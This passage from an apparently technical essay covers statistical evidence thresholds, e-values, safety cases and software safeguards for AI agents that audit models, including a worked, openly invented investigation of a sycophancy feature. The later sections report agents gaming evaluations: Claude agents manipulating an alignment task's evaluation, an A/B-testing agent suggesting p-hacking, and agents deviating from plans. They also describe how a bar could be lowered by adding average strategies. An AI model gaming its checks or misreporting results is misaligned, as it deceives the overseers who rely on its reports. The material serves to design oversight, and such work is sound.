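Strong evidence seems to require little extra data. If an explanation is right 75% of the time, the evidence for it grows by 0.131 log units per pair, so each tenfold increase in the threshold takes only about 18 more pairs.

This assumes that the experiment is sound. Suppose there is a probability $q$ of a hidden flaw that would make a worthless explanation win 75% of pairs as well, such as French prompts that are all shorter than their controls. If the agent's wealth is $M$, the likelihood ratio that allows for the flaw is

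$$\frac{1}{(1-q)/M + q}$$

This can never exceed $1/q$, however many pairs the agent runs. The last column of the table shows the effect of a 1% chance of such a flaw:

| Threshold | Trials needed | Lowest starting probability that it lifts to 95% | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 49% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 106 | 0.0019% | 100 |

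Doubling the number of trials from 53 to 106 raises the likelihood ratio only from 91 to 100, even though it appears to strengthen the evidence a thousandfold. The agent would learn much more by running 53 trials on each of two differently designed experiments. If their flaws are independent, the combined ratio is 91 × 91, or about 8,300.

In particle physics, a high statistical bar guards against chance results but not against faulty equipment. Physicists usually announce a discovery only at "five sigma", which means that chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, at about six sigma. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

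Drug regulators have traditionally asked for two successful trials. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each one, so it would pass both about once in 1,600 tries. This bar is far lower than five sigma, but a second trial with different doctors and patients can expose a fault that would persist in a single larger trial.

### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

The stakes may also change once the results are in. An agent might test a feature's label for use in a database, get a very strong result, and then learn that its developer now wants to build a safety monitor on that feature. In ordinary testing, the strength of the result doesn't help. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) points out that with a level fixed at 5%, p-values of 0.04 and 0.000001 lead to the same decision. Claiming a stricter level after seeing the result breaks the test's guarantee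 on its error rate.

Grünwald shows how with a vaccine. Officials can vaccinate people over 60, people over 40, or everyone. If the vaccine doesn't work well enough, these actions cost 20, 100 and 500 units respectively, and the officials want the expected loss in that case to be at most 1. They choose the most drastic action for which the p-value times the cost is no more than 1. This means acting at p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, and the expected loss is

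$$(0.05 - 0.01)\times 20 + (0.01 - 0.002)\times 100 + 0.002 \times 500 = 2.6$$

Adding further actions can make the loss grow without limit.

The rule also fails when advisers propose only one action to accept or reject, if they choose it after seeing the data. In Grünwald's example, they propose the 20-unit action when the p-value is above 0.02, the 100-unit action when it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and the 500-unit action below that. Grünwald calculates an expected loss of 3. That figure seems to include p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, where the rule would reject the 100-unit action. Without them, the expected loss is 2, still twice the limit.

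With an e-value $E$, the officials can take any action whose cost if the null hypothesis is true satisfies

$$L \le E \times \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the expected loss that they are willing to accept in that case. The proof takes one line. The loss never exceeds $E\ell$, and $E$ averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the expected loss is at most $\ell$. It doesn't matter who proposed the action, or when, or why.

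In the feature example, suppose the label gets 17 hits in 20 pairs. The p-value is 0.0013, and the wealth from betting on 75% is 123. With $\ell = 1$, the developer may use the feature in a monitor if a wrong label would cause a loss of 100 units there, but not to retrain the model if a wrong label would cause a loss of 500. If the developer had used the inverse of the p-value instead of the wealth, it would have accepted both uses, since 1/0.0013 is more than 700.

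This makes e-values useful in a published report, because readers can apply them to decisions that nobody had planned. Grünwald imagines a company that returns to a 15-year-old drug study after production has become cheaper. A developer who finds a new use for an old model could use an audit log in the same way. For this to work, the agent must choose its e-value before seeing the data, and the choice of $\ell$ must not depend on the data.

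Grünwald suggests setting $\ell$ to the cost of doing nothing when action was needed. This is less cautious about false alarms than it may seem. The cost-ratio rule recommends action when

$$C_{\text{false}} < M \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times C_{\text{miss}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and $M$ is the likelihood ratio. The two rules agree if $\ell$ equals the prior odds times the cost of a miss. Setting $\ell$ to the full cost of a miss therefore amounts to starting at 50%. For a problem with a prior of 1 in 1,000, it allows 999 times as much loss from false alarms as the cost-ratio rule does.

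### What the guarantee means

When an agent chooses a level of 0.1% after seeing the data, more than 0.1% of the claims it makes at that level can be false. Suppose that a null hypothesis is true and that the agent's e-value is 1,000 in 0.05% of investigations, 20 in 2.5%, and 0 in the rest. If the agent reports a finding at the 0.1% level when it gets 1,000 and at the 5% level when it gets 20, all of its findings at both levels are false, because the null hypothesis is true.

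The guarantee instead limits how often false claims occur in proportion to their strength. If $\tilde\alpha$ is the level that the agent chooses, then under the null hypothesis

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(\text{false finding} \mid \tilde\alpha)}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \le 1$$

In the example, this average is 0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.025 × 20 = 1, so the agent just meets the condition.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is the right condition. Some instead require the overall probability of a false finding to be no more than the average level chosen. But an agent could meet that requirement and still make false claims at the 0.1% level in 4.5% of investigations. If it chose the 5% level in all the others and reported nothing in them, its average level would be 4.8%. Under the ratio condition, the same agent scores 45 and fails.

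*Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) proves that only the ratio condition meets three requirements. The condition must depend only on how often the agent reports each decision. It must match the ordinary false positive rate when the level is fixed. And if an agent picks a level without looking at the data, a choice among valid tests must remain valid and a choice among invalid ones must remain invalid. Someone who rejects one of these requirements can still prefer another condition.

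### When another experiment is worth running

The bar determines what an agent may do with its evidence, but not whether it should look for more. For that, it can compare the cost of another experiment with the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision. The agent should continue while

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } a] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of } a \mid \text{result}]\Big] \;>\; c$$

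where $a$ is the action, such as holding or releasing the model, and $c$ is the cost of the experiment, including delay.

Suppose the suspicion is 2%, a needless hold costs \$10 million, and a miss costs \$990 million. The developer should hold the model, at an expected cost of \$9.8 million. An agent then proposes another audit with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. A clean result would lower the suspicion to 0.2%, and the developer could release the model. With the audit, the expected cost falls to about \$2.5 million, allowing for both kinds of error. The audit is therefore worth running if its total cost is less than \$7.3 million.

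If the audit had a detection rate of 35.5%, like the AuditBench agent with chat tools, a clean result would lower the suspicion only to 1.4%. The developer would hold the model whatever the audit found, so the audit has no value for this decision.

But an agent that looks only one experiment ahead may stop too soon. Two clean results from independent audits of this kind would lower the suspicion to 0.93%, just below the bar, and the pair would be worth about \$600,000. If both audits tend to miss the same problems, as in the earlier example with easy and hard problems, two clean results leave the suspicion at 1.1%, still above the bar, and the pair is worth nothing. The agent therefore has to plan several experiments ahead and know how much they overlap.

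*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies this kind of planning to drug approval. A company tests a drug in stages, and a regulator multiplies the e-values from each stage and approves the drug if the product reaches 20. Before each stage, the company chooses how many patients to enrol or gives up. The researchers calculate the company's best choice for every state of the evidence by working backwards from the last possible stage. Under the resulting stopping rule, the company gives up once the number of failures passes a limit that depends on the number of successes.

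In the main example, an antibiotic works in 65% of patients and has to beat a 50% benchmark. Each trial costs \$48.9 million plus \$66,000 per patient. Approval is worth \$240 million to the company and \$2 billion to society. Four 200-patient trials would cost about \$248 million, more than the company could earn, so it may give up when society would prefer it to continue. Refunding 10.8% of the trial costs on approval reduces the chance of this by about 22% and raises the benefit to society by about 5.5%. The staged plan raises that benefit by more than 35% compared with a single large trial that has its own best subsidy.

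The choice of bet also matters. With a 50% benchmark, the e-value in this example grows only if the drug works in more than 62% of patients. If it worked in 120 out of 200, the p-value would be about 0.003, but the e-value would be only 0.018. The company might then abandon a drug that beats the benchmark. Artola Velasco and colleagues allow for other e-values, and one based on a bet on a smaller improvement would avoid this problem.

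AI developers may face a similar conflict of interest. A developer bears the losses from a delay, but other people may bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless hold overall, but only nine times as much to the developer. The developer would then hold the model only if the chance of a problem were at least 10%, instead of 1%, and would stop testing sooner than the public would want.

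### Whose values set the bar

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

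Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let the people who have to act decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A doctor who treats children and a vet who treats monkeys need different levels of certainty that it is safe, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit them both, but they can both use the same probability. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it.

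Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values matter even before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes false alarms more likely and misses less likely.

An investigating agent makes similar choices when it grades transcripts. If a model disables a safety monitor while trying to fix a crash, the agent has to decide whether this counts as sabotage or incompetence. Strict and lenient grading produce different detection and false alarm rates, and therefore different probabilities.

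Jeffrey's position still has practical merit, because an agent can publish its e-value, raw counts and grading rules and let each reader set their own bar. The agent has to stop at some point, though, and a reader with more at stake may need stronger evidence than it collected. With an e-process, that reader can have the agent continue the same bet from where it stopped.

### What safety cases and company policies require

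Many industries use a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

The definition doesn't specify how compelling the case must be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that standards for cars and aircraft software can set how much rigour each level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, so their developers have to decide this themselves.

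Barrett and colleagues also show how demanding a numerical standard could be. They took a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed 99.3% confidence, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. To bring the total doubt below 1%, each would need about 99.86%. Several independent arguments for the same claim might make such a standard easier to meet.

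Where a number does appear, it may only be an illustration. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's own threshold of 0.25. The comparison leaves out uncertainty in the estimate. If the score were a failure rate from 18 failures in 100 independent trials, the data would not quite rule out a true rate of 0.25 at 95% confidence.

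*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends matching the rigour of a safety case to how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well they could control it. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The published case didn't assess these factors or define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above \$1 billion from a single incident. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour.

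They also found a weakness that more test runs could not fix. The case relied on the assumption that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Even a perfectly accurate evaluation of stealth can't rule out harm that doesn't require stealth.

Company policy can be precise about capabilities and still vague about evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes numerical tests for when AI has automated AI research, such as a doubling of the rate of progress. For safety, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" and describes the measures this will probably require, but it doesn't attach a probability to "strong". It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once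 AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate it. In a February note on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The policy is clearer about who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually make these judgements for the whole industry.

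Laws and official codes have begun to quantify AI risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers of casualties and amounts of damage, but these measure the size of a harm, not the strength of the evidence for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers must compare each systemic risk with tiers set in advance and quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in their evaluations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The code is voluntary but is meant to help companies comply with binding rules, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

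Published risk reports often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of another risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the new report.

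Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much a change from "very low" to "low" matters. If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 0.9%, both are below a 1% bar, but if "low" means 2%, the decision should change. It is also hard to tell whether a developer and its reviewer disagree about the evidence or about how much evidence the claim needs. A developer can avoid this confusion by writing down the cost ratio and the resulting bar before its agent begins the audit.

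## A complete investigation, worked with numbers

The investigation in this section and its results are invented, but the calculations are real. A developer notices that its chat model sometimes flatters people who say what they do for a living. An agent suspects that one of the model's sparse autoencoder features is responsible, and the developer wants to build a monitor on that feature. A wrong answer would waste a few weeks of work, so the developer accepts an overall false positive rate of 5%. A decision to block a release would need a threshold based on the consequences of getting that decision wrong.

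### From a suspicion to a frozen claim

The agent has an exploration budget of 400 replies. It writes ten messages from users who mention their profession. The target answers each message once normally and 39 more times, each time with a different candidate feature removed by setting its activation to zero. Removing feature 4127 makes the reply less flattering for nine of the ten messages.

The agent picked this feature because it scored best out of 39. If none of them had any effect and their results were independent, at least one would still score nine or ten about 34% of the time. The exploration is therefore useful only for choosing which feature to test.

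The agent proposes a claim, and the software that runs the investigation freezes it along with the rest of the test:

| Part of the test | Frozen version |
|---|---|
| Component | Feature 4127 in one fixed copy of the target |
| Claim | Removing it makes replies to users who state their profession less flattering |
| Prompts | Random draws from 600 messages that the agent has not seen, all stating a profession and half also stating an opinion |
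| Comparison | Removing one of 20 control features that are about as active on such messages, picked at random for each prompt |
| Null hypothesis | Removing 4127 gives the less flattering of the two replies at most half the time |
| Bet | A hit rate of 75%, so a hit multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a miss by 0.5 |
| Confirm | At 40 for the first claim, 80 for the second and 160 for the third |
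| Abandon | Below 0.1 at the end of a batch |
| Budget | 60 pairs of replies per claim, in batches of ten, and at most three claims |

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing its features with a random set of the same size.

A second language model acts as judge. It sees the message and both replies in random order, and picks the more flattering one. The judge in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, also rates whether a reply is coherent. The same check is useful here because removing a feature can make a reply incoherent, and an incoherent reply can seem less flattering even if the feature has nothing to do with flattery. If removing feature 4127 leaves an incoherent reply, the pair counts as a miss.

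Before the test begins, the software checks the judge on two cases with known answers. When the judge compares one control feature with another, it rates the first as less flattering in 21 of 40 pairs, close to the expected half. When it compares a plain reply with one written to flatter, it picks the flattering one in 38 of 40 pairs.

### Six batches and one change of claim

The software releases ten messages at a time and updates the evidence after each batch:

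| Claim | Pairs so far | Hits in the batch | Hits so far | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (needs 40) | 10 | 7 | 7 | 2.14 | Continue |
| | 20 | 5 | 12 | 0.51 | Continue |
| | 30 | 4 | 16 | 0.04 | Abandon |
| Second (needs 80) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6.41 | Continue |
| | 20 | 7 | 15 | 13.7 | Continue |
| | 30 | 8 | 23 | 87.7 | Confirm |

After the first claim fails, the agent reads the 30 pairs and notices that the user also stated an opinion in 13 of them. Of those 13, 11 were hits, compared with only five of the other 17. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) provides some support for this pattern. It found that a user's stated opinion triggers sycophancy but claimed expertise does not. The agent proposes a second claim, limited to users who state both a profession and an opinion.

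Because the claim has changed, the software restarts the evidence at 1 and draws unused messages that contain an opinion. Rescoring the 13 old pairs would give the new claim evidence of 21.6 straight away. The new claim passes after 30 new messages, with 23 hits.

The agent still knows little about the size of the effect. A 95% confidence sequence for the hit rate runs from just under 50% to 94%, though this method is less sensitive than the bet on 75%.

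The result also leaves part of the original suspicion untested. Every message in the second test stated a profession, so the opinion alone might trigger the effect. Testing this would require a third claim, new messages with and without a profession, and evidence of 160. If the third claim were right 75% of the time, reaching 160 would take about 39 pairs.

### Four ways to end

Each claim can end in one of four ways. In this investigation, the first claim was abandoned and the second was confirmed. The sample sentences for the other two endings describe hypothetical results.

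| Ending | When it applies | Sample sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The evidence reaches the claim's threshold | "When users stated a profession and an opinion, removing feature 4127 gave a less flattering reply than removing a control feature in 23 of 30 new pairs (evidence 87.7, threshold 80). This was the second claim tested, and it does not show that the profession matters." |
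| Abandoned as unpromising | The evidence falls below 0.1 | "For users who stated a profession, with or without an opinion, removing feature 4127 gave the less flattering reply in 16 of 30 pairs. Testing stopped because the expected effect looked unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible." |
| Inconclusive | The budget runs out first | "Removing feature 4127 gave the less flattering reply in 39 of 60 pairs. The plausible range is 45% to 82%, so the test could not tell a useful effect from none." |
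| Escalated | Something dangerous appears, at any stage | "In one exploratory reply, the target praised a nurse's plan to give ten times the normal dose of a drug. Nobody has measured how often this happens or whether feature 4127 contributes. A person should review the reply now." |

The agent can raise the alarm after a single reply, without waiting for the evidence to reach a threshold, because a needless review does little harm compared with a missed danger. The software then pauses the investigation until a person has looked at it, and the agent can't withdraw the alarm.

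Abandoning a claim early can't create a false finding. As *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) points out, this kind of stopping only ends tests without a positive result, so it reduces power. The loss is limited here because, if a claim really is right 75% of the time, its evidence has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.1, by Ville's inequality with the two hypotheses swapped. The developer may also overrule the software and continue testing the first claim from its evidence of 0.04. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) makes the same point about trials, where researchers can ignore a signal to give up without losing control of the error rates.

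Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, report a real investigation that ended much like the first claim. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that would predict when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They measured the probability that the direction ranks a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They set the pass mark at 0.70 in advance.

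In a pilot on one model, the direction scored 0.81 on the data used to find it, but 0.53 on questions left out. With more data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.58 and 0.55 for the two models. The same procedure scored a perfect 1.00 at detecting whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a direction when there was one. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to test whether the direction caused the behaviour, but only if it first passed on left-out questions. It didn't pass, so they stopped there.

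An agent also needs permission to report that it found nothing. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models search for profitable trading strategies, with about 100 attempts per search. In some searches, a strategy had to beat a bar set at an estimate of the best score luck alone would produce, and the agent could otherwise report "no certifiable discovery". Agents gave that report in 36 of 37 runs with the bar, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. No strategy from either group made a return clearly different from zero on later data, so the bar changed what the agents claimed much more than what they found. A version that stopped once the bar had stayed above the best score for three attempts in a row reached the same result with about a twelfth of the attempts.

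### The software holds the rule

In the invented investigation, the agent explores, proposes claims and explains results. The surrounding software freezes each claim, releases the messages, runs the judge, calculates the evidence, records every run and determines which ending applies.

An agent that controls its own test can make the test easier, and sometimes tries to. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents had to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents also repeatedly tried to manipulate the evaluation. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and bypassed the teacher.

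An agent can sometimes manipulate a rule even when it can't edit it. Gençay's bar rises with the number of strategies tried and with how widely their scores vary. An agent can therefore lower it by adding strategies with average scores, because the drop in variation lowers the bar more than the higher count raises it. By Gençay's formula, going from 50 attempts to 100 this way lowers the bar by about 22%. One remedy is to never let the bar fall. The thresholds of 40, 80 and 160 avoid the problem because they depend only on how many claims the agent has tested.

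Several recent projects show how software can enforce such rules:

- **Freezing the plan:** the program used by Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, refuses to start an experiment unless the plan matches the committed version byte for byte. Any departure goes into a log that nobody can overwrite. *SlowLab* (2026) did the same with digital fingerprints of 167 files.
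- **Withholding data:** in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to work out from two models' weights which one was sycophantic and which attention head was involved. The researcher then checked that head on 200 prompts Claude had never seen.
- **Controlling the end:** the agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) can only propose an experiment or ask to stop. Each proposal has to include a numerical result that would count as failure, and a separate program enforces the end of the run.

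Meta combines several of these safeguards in an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every number in a report's tables and figures. Another program rejects the report if a section is empty or if a figure doesn't link to the analysis that produced it. When the agent answered questions on a forum, where no such checks applied, its accuracy dropped noticeably.

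These safeguards didn't stop the agent from giving bad advice. In some sessions, it recommended ways to make a result look significant, such as removing days with unfavourable readings, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every number was correct. Some users had encouraged this. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the result was significant, and another wanted valid reasons to exclude a particular date.

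Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, data excluded after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. The audit allows free exploration when the aim is to find a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't say how common the bad advice was or whether the audits have reduced it.

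### Signs of failure in the log

The log of the invented investigation would reveal most ways of breaking its rules:

| Failure | What it could do here | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded trials | The agent tests feature 4127 several times and submits the best run | The target answered more requests than the log contains, or run numbers are missing |
| Dropped prompts | Discarding ten of the first claim's 14 misses as badly worded raises its evidence from 0.04 to 41, which passes | The software released 30 messages but scored only 20 |
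| An altered judge | New instructions turn misses into hits | The fingerprint of the judge's instructions changes, or old pairs get new verdicts |
| A shifted claim | The report leaves out "and an opinion" | The wording in the report differs from the frozen claim |
| A wrongly computed test | The second claim starts at 21.6 instead of 1, so four straight hits confirm it | Recalculating from the hits and misses gives a different number |

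*SlowLab* shows how to check for the first two. An audit confirmed that every planned run had exactly one record and that all 21,134 model calls went to the planned model with the planned settings. The audit also compared the total cost, recalculated from the individual calls, with the amount booked. If an agent had made extra calls through the same account, the two totals would have differed.

The judge can make mistakes even if no one tampers with it. Aamir and Bin Adil's program searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so in one batch it recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. They noticed because a small model could not have been that accurate. Checking only whether a reply contained the right answer also underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often the models gave in, because a model often mentions the right answer while abandoning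 it. An investigator should therefore keep every reply so that someone can grade it again.

Readers can spot a shifted claim most easily when the report has to quote the frozen one. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, ten of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a decision rule from the plan when the instructions were neutral, but only two did when the instructions asked for results that favoured the hypothesis. Claude Code also exceeded its plan in every neutral run, producing about 2.6 times as many estimates as planned. Either a missing decision rule or the extra estimates could have prompted a reader to check the verdict.

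Recalculation catches arithmetic errors, but not faults in the raw data. Otterson compared two AI models at writing software tests and at first found a difference with a p-value of $9.5 \times 10^{-66}$. The program had been cutting off long replies without recording it, which mostly affected the more verbose model. A reviewer found the fault only after all the runs were complete, and once Otterson fixed it, there was no significant difference. A similar cutoff could spoil the flattery test if removing feature 4127 changed the length of replies, so the log should record why each reply ended.

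Recalculation also can't show that the agent chose a suitable test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well agents choose one. Each of its 425 tasks gives an agent a question and a dataset from economics, biology or medicine. The agent must choose a statistical test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

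GPT-5.4 made the right decision in 92.9% of attempts at the easier tasks but only 58.3% at the harder ones, where tossing a coin would score 50%. It reached both the right decision and a p-value close to the reference in just 30.5% of attempts at the harder tasks. In one task, about whether tumours with more mutations also contain a larger share of cancer cells, the agent noticed a few extreme values but still used a method sensitive to them, and it reported a strong association. A method based on ranks, which limits their influence, showed none.

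Some of the harder tasks have deliberately corrupted data. A p-value that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, since several methods may be defensible. Newer models may also do better. But the errors suggest where to look. Miao and colleagues inspected 213 failed attempts by a small model they had trained for this work. The largest group, 78, came from the choice of method or study design, 65 came from mishandled data, and none was a pure calculation error.

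Even when code does the arithmetic, someone therefore still needs to check the choice of test. The flattery investigation makes this easier by deciding, before any data arrive, to score each result as a hit or a miss. P-Bench covers only single hypotheses at a fixed 5% level, so it doesn't show how well agents handle restarts or several claims.

### Ending failing runs early

Some runs go wrong long before they end, for example because the agent misunderstands its task. Many systems use a verifier, a model that scores each step by how likely the run is to succeed. But a fixed cut-off on these scores doesn't limit how many good runs it stops. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores into a sequential test that limits this number.

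The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. E-valuator first learns from past runs with known outcomes. After each step $t$ of a new run, it estimates

$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores so far} \mid \text{the run will fail})}{P(\text{scores so far} \mid \text{the run will succeed})}$$

and stops the run if $M_t$ passes a threshold. If these probabilities were known exactly, $M_t$ would behave like a bettor's wealth, and a threshold of $1/\alpha$ would stop at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. Because they are estimates, E-valuator sets the threshold using a separate set of past successes. It finds the highest value that $M_t$ reached in each one and chooses a threshold that few of them exceeded.

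With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold computed from past runs is guaranteed to stop no more than a share $\alpha$ of successful runs. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4.5% and $\delta$ to 0.5%. With these values, computing the threshold alone requires at least 116 past successes. With fewer, E-valuator sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run.

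The guarantee covers only false alarms. The number of failing runs E-valuator catches depends on the verifier, and a run that is allowed to finish may still be wrong. On one set of questions, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. A cut-off on the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs, but also 60% of successful ones. On maths problems, one setting used 84% of the original tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

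The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the past ones. An investigating agent's run succeeds if it ends in a correct report, so the past runs need targets with known answers, including some clean models. If every successful past run ended in a discovery, E-valuator might treat an uneventful run as a failing one and stop an agent that was about to report, correctly, that it had found nothing. The log should keep every run that E-valuator stops, along with the evidence at that point, as with any other discarded run.
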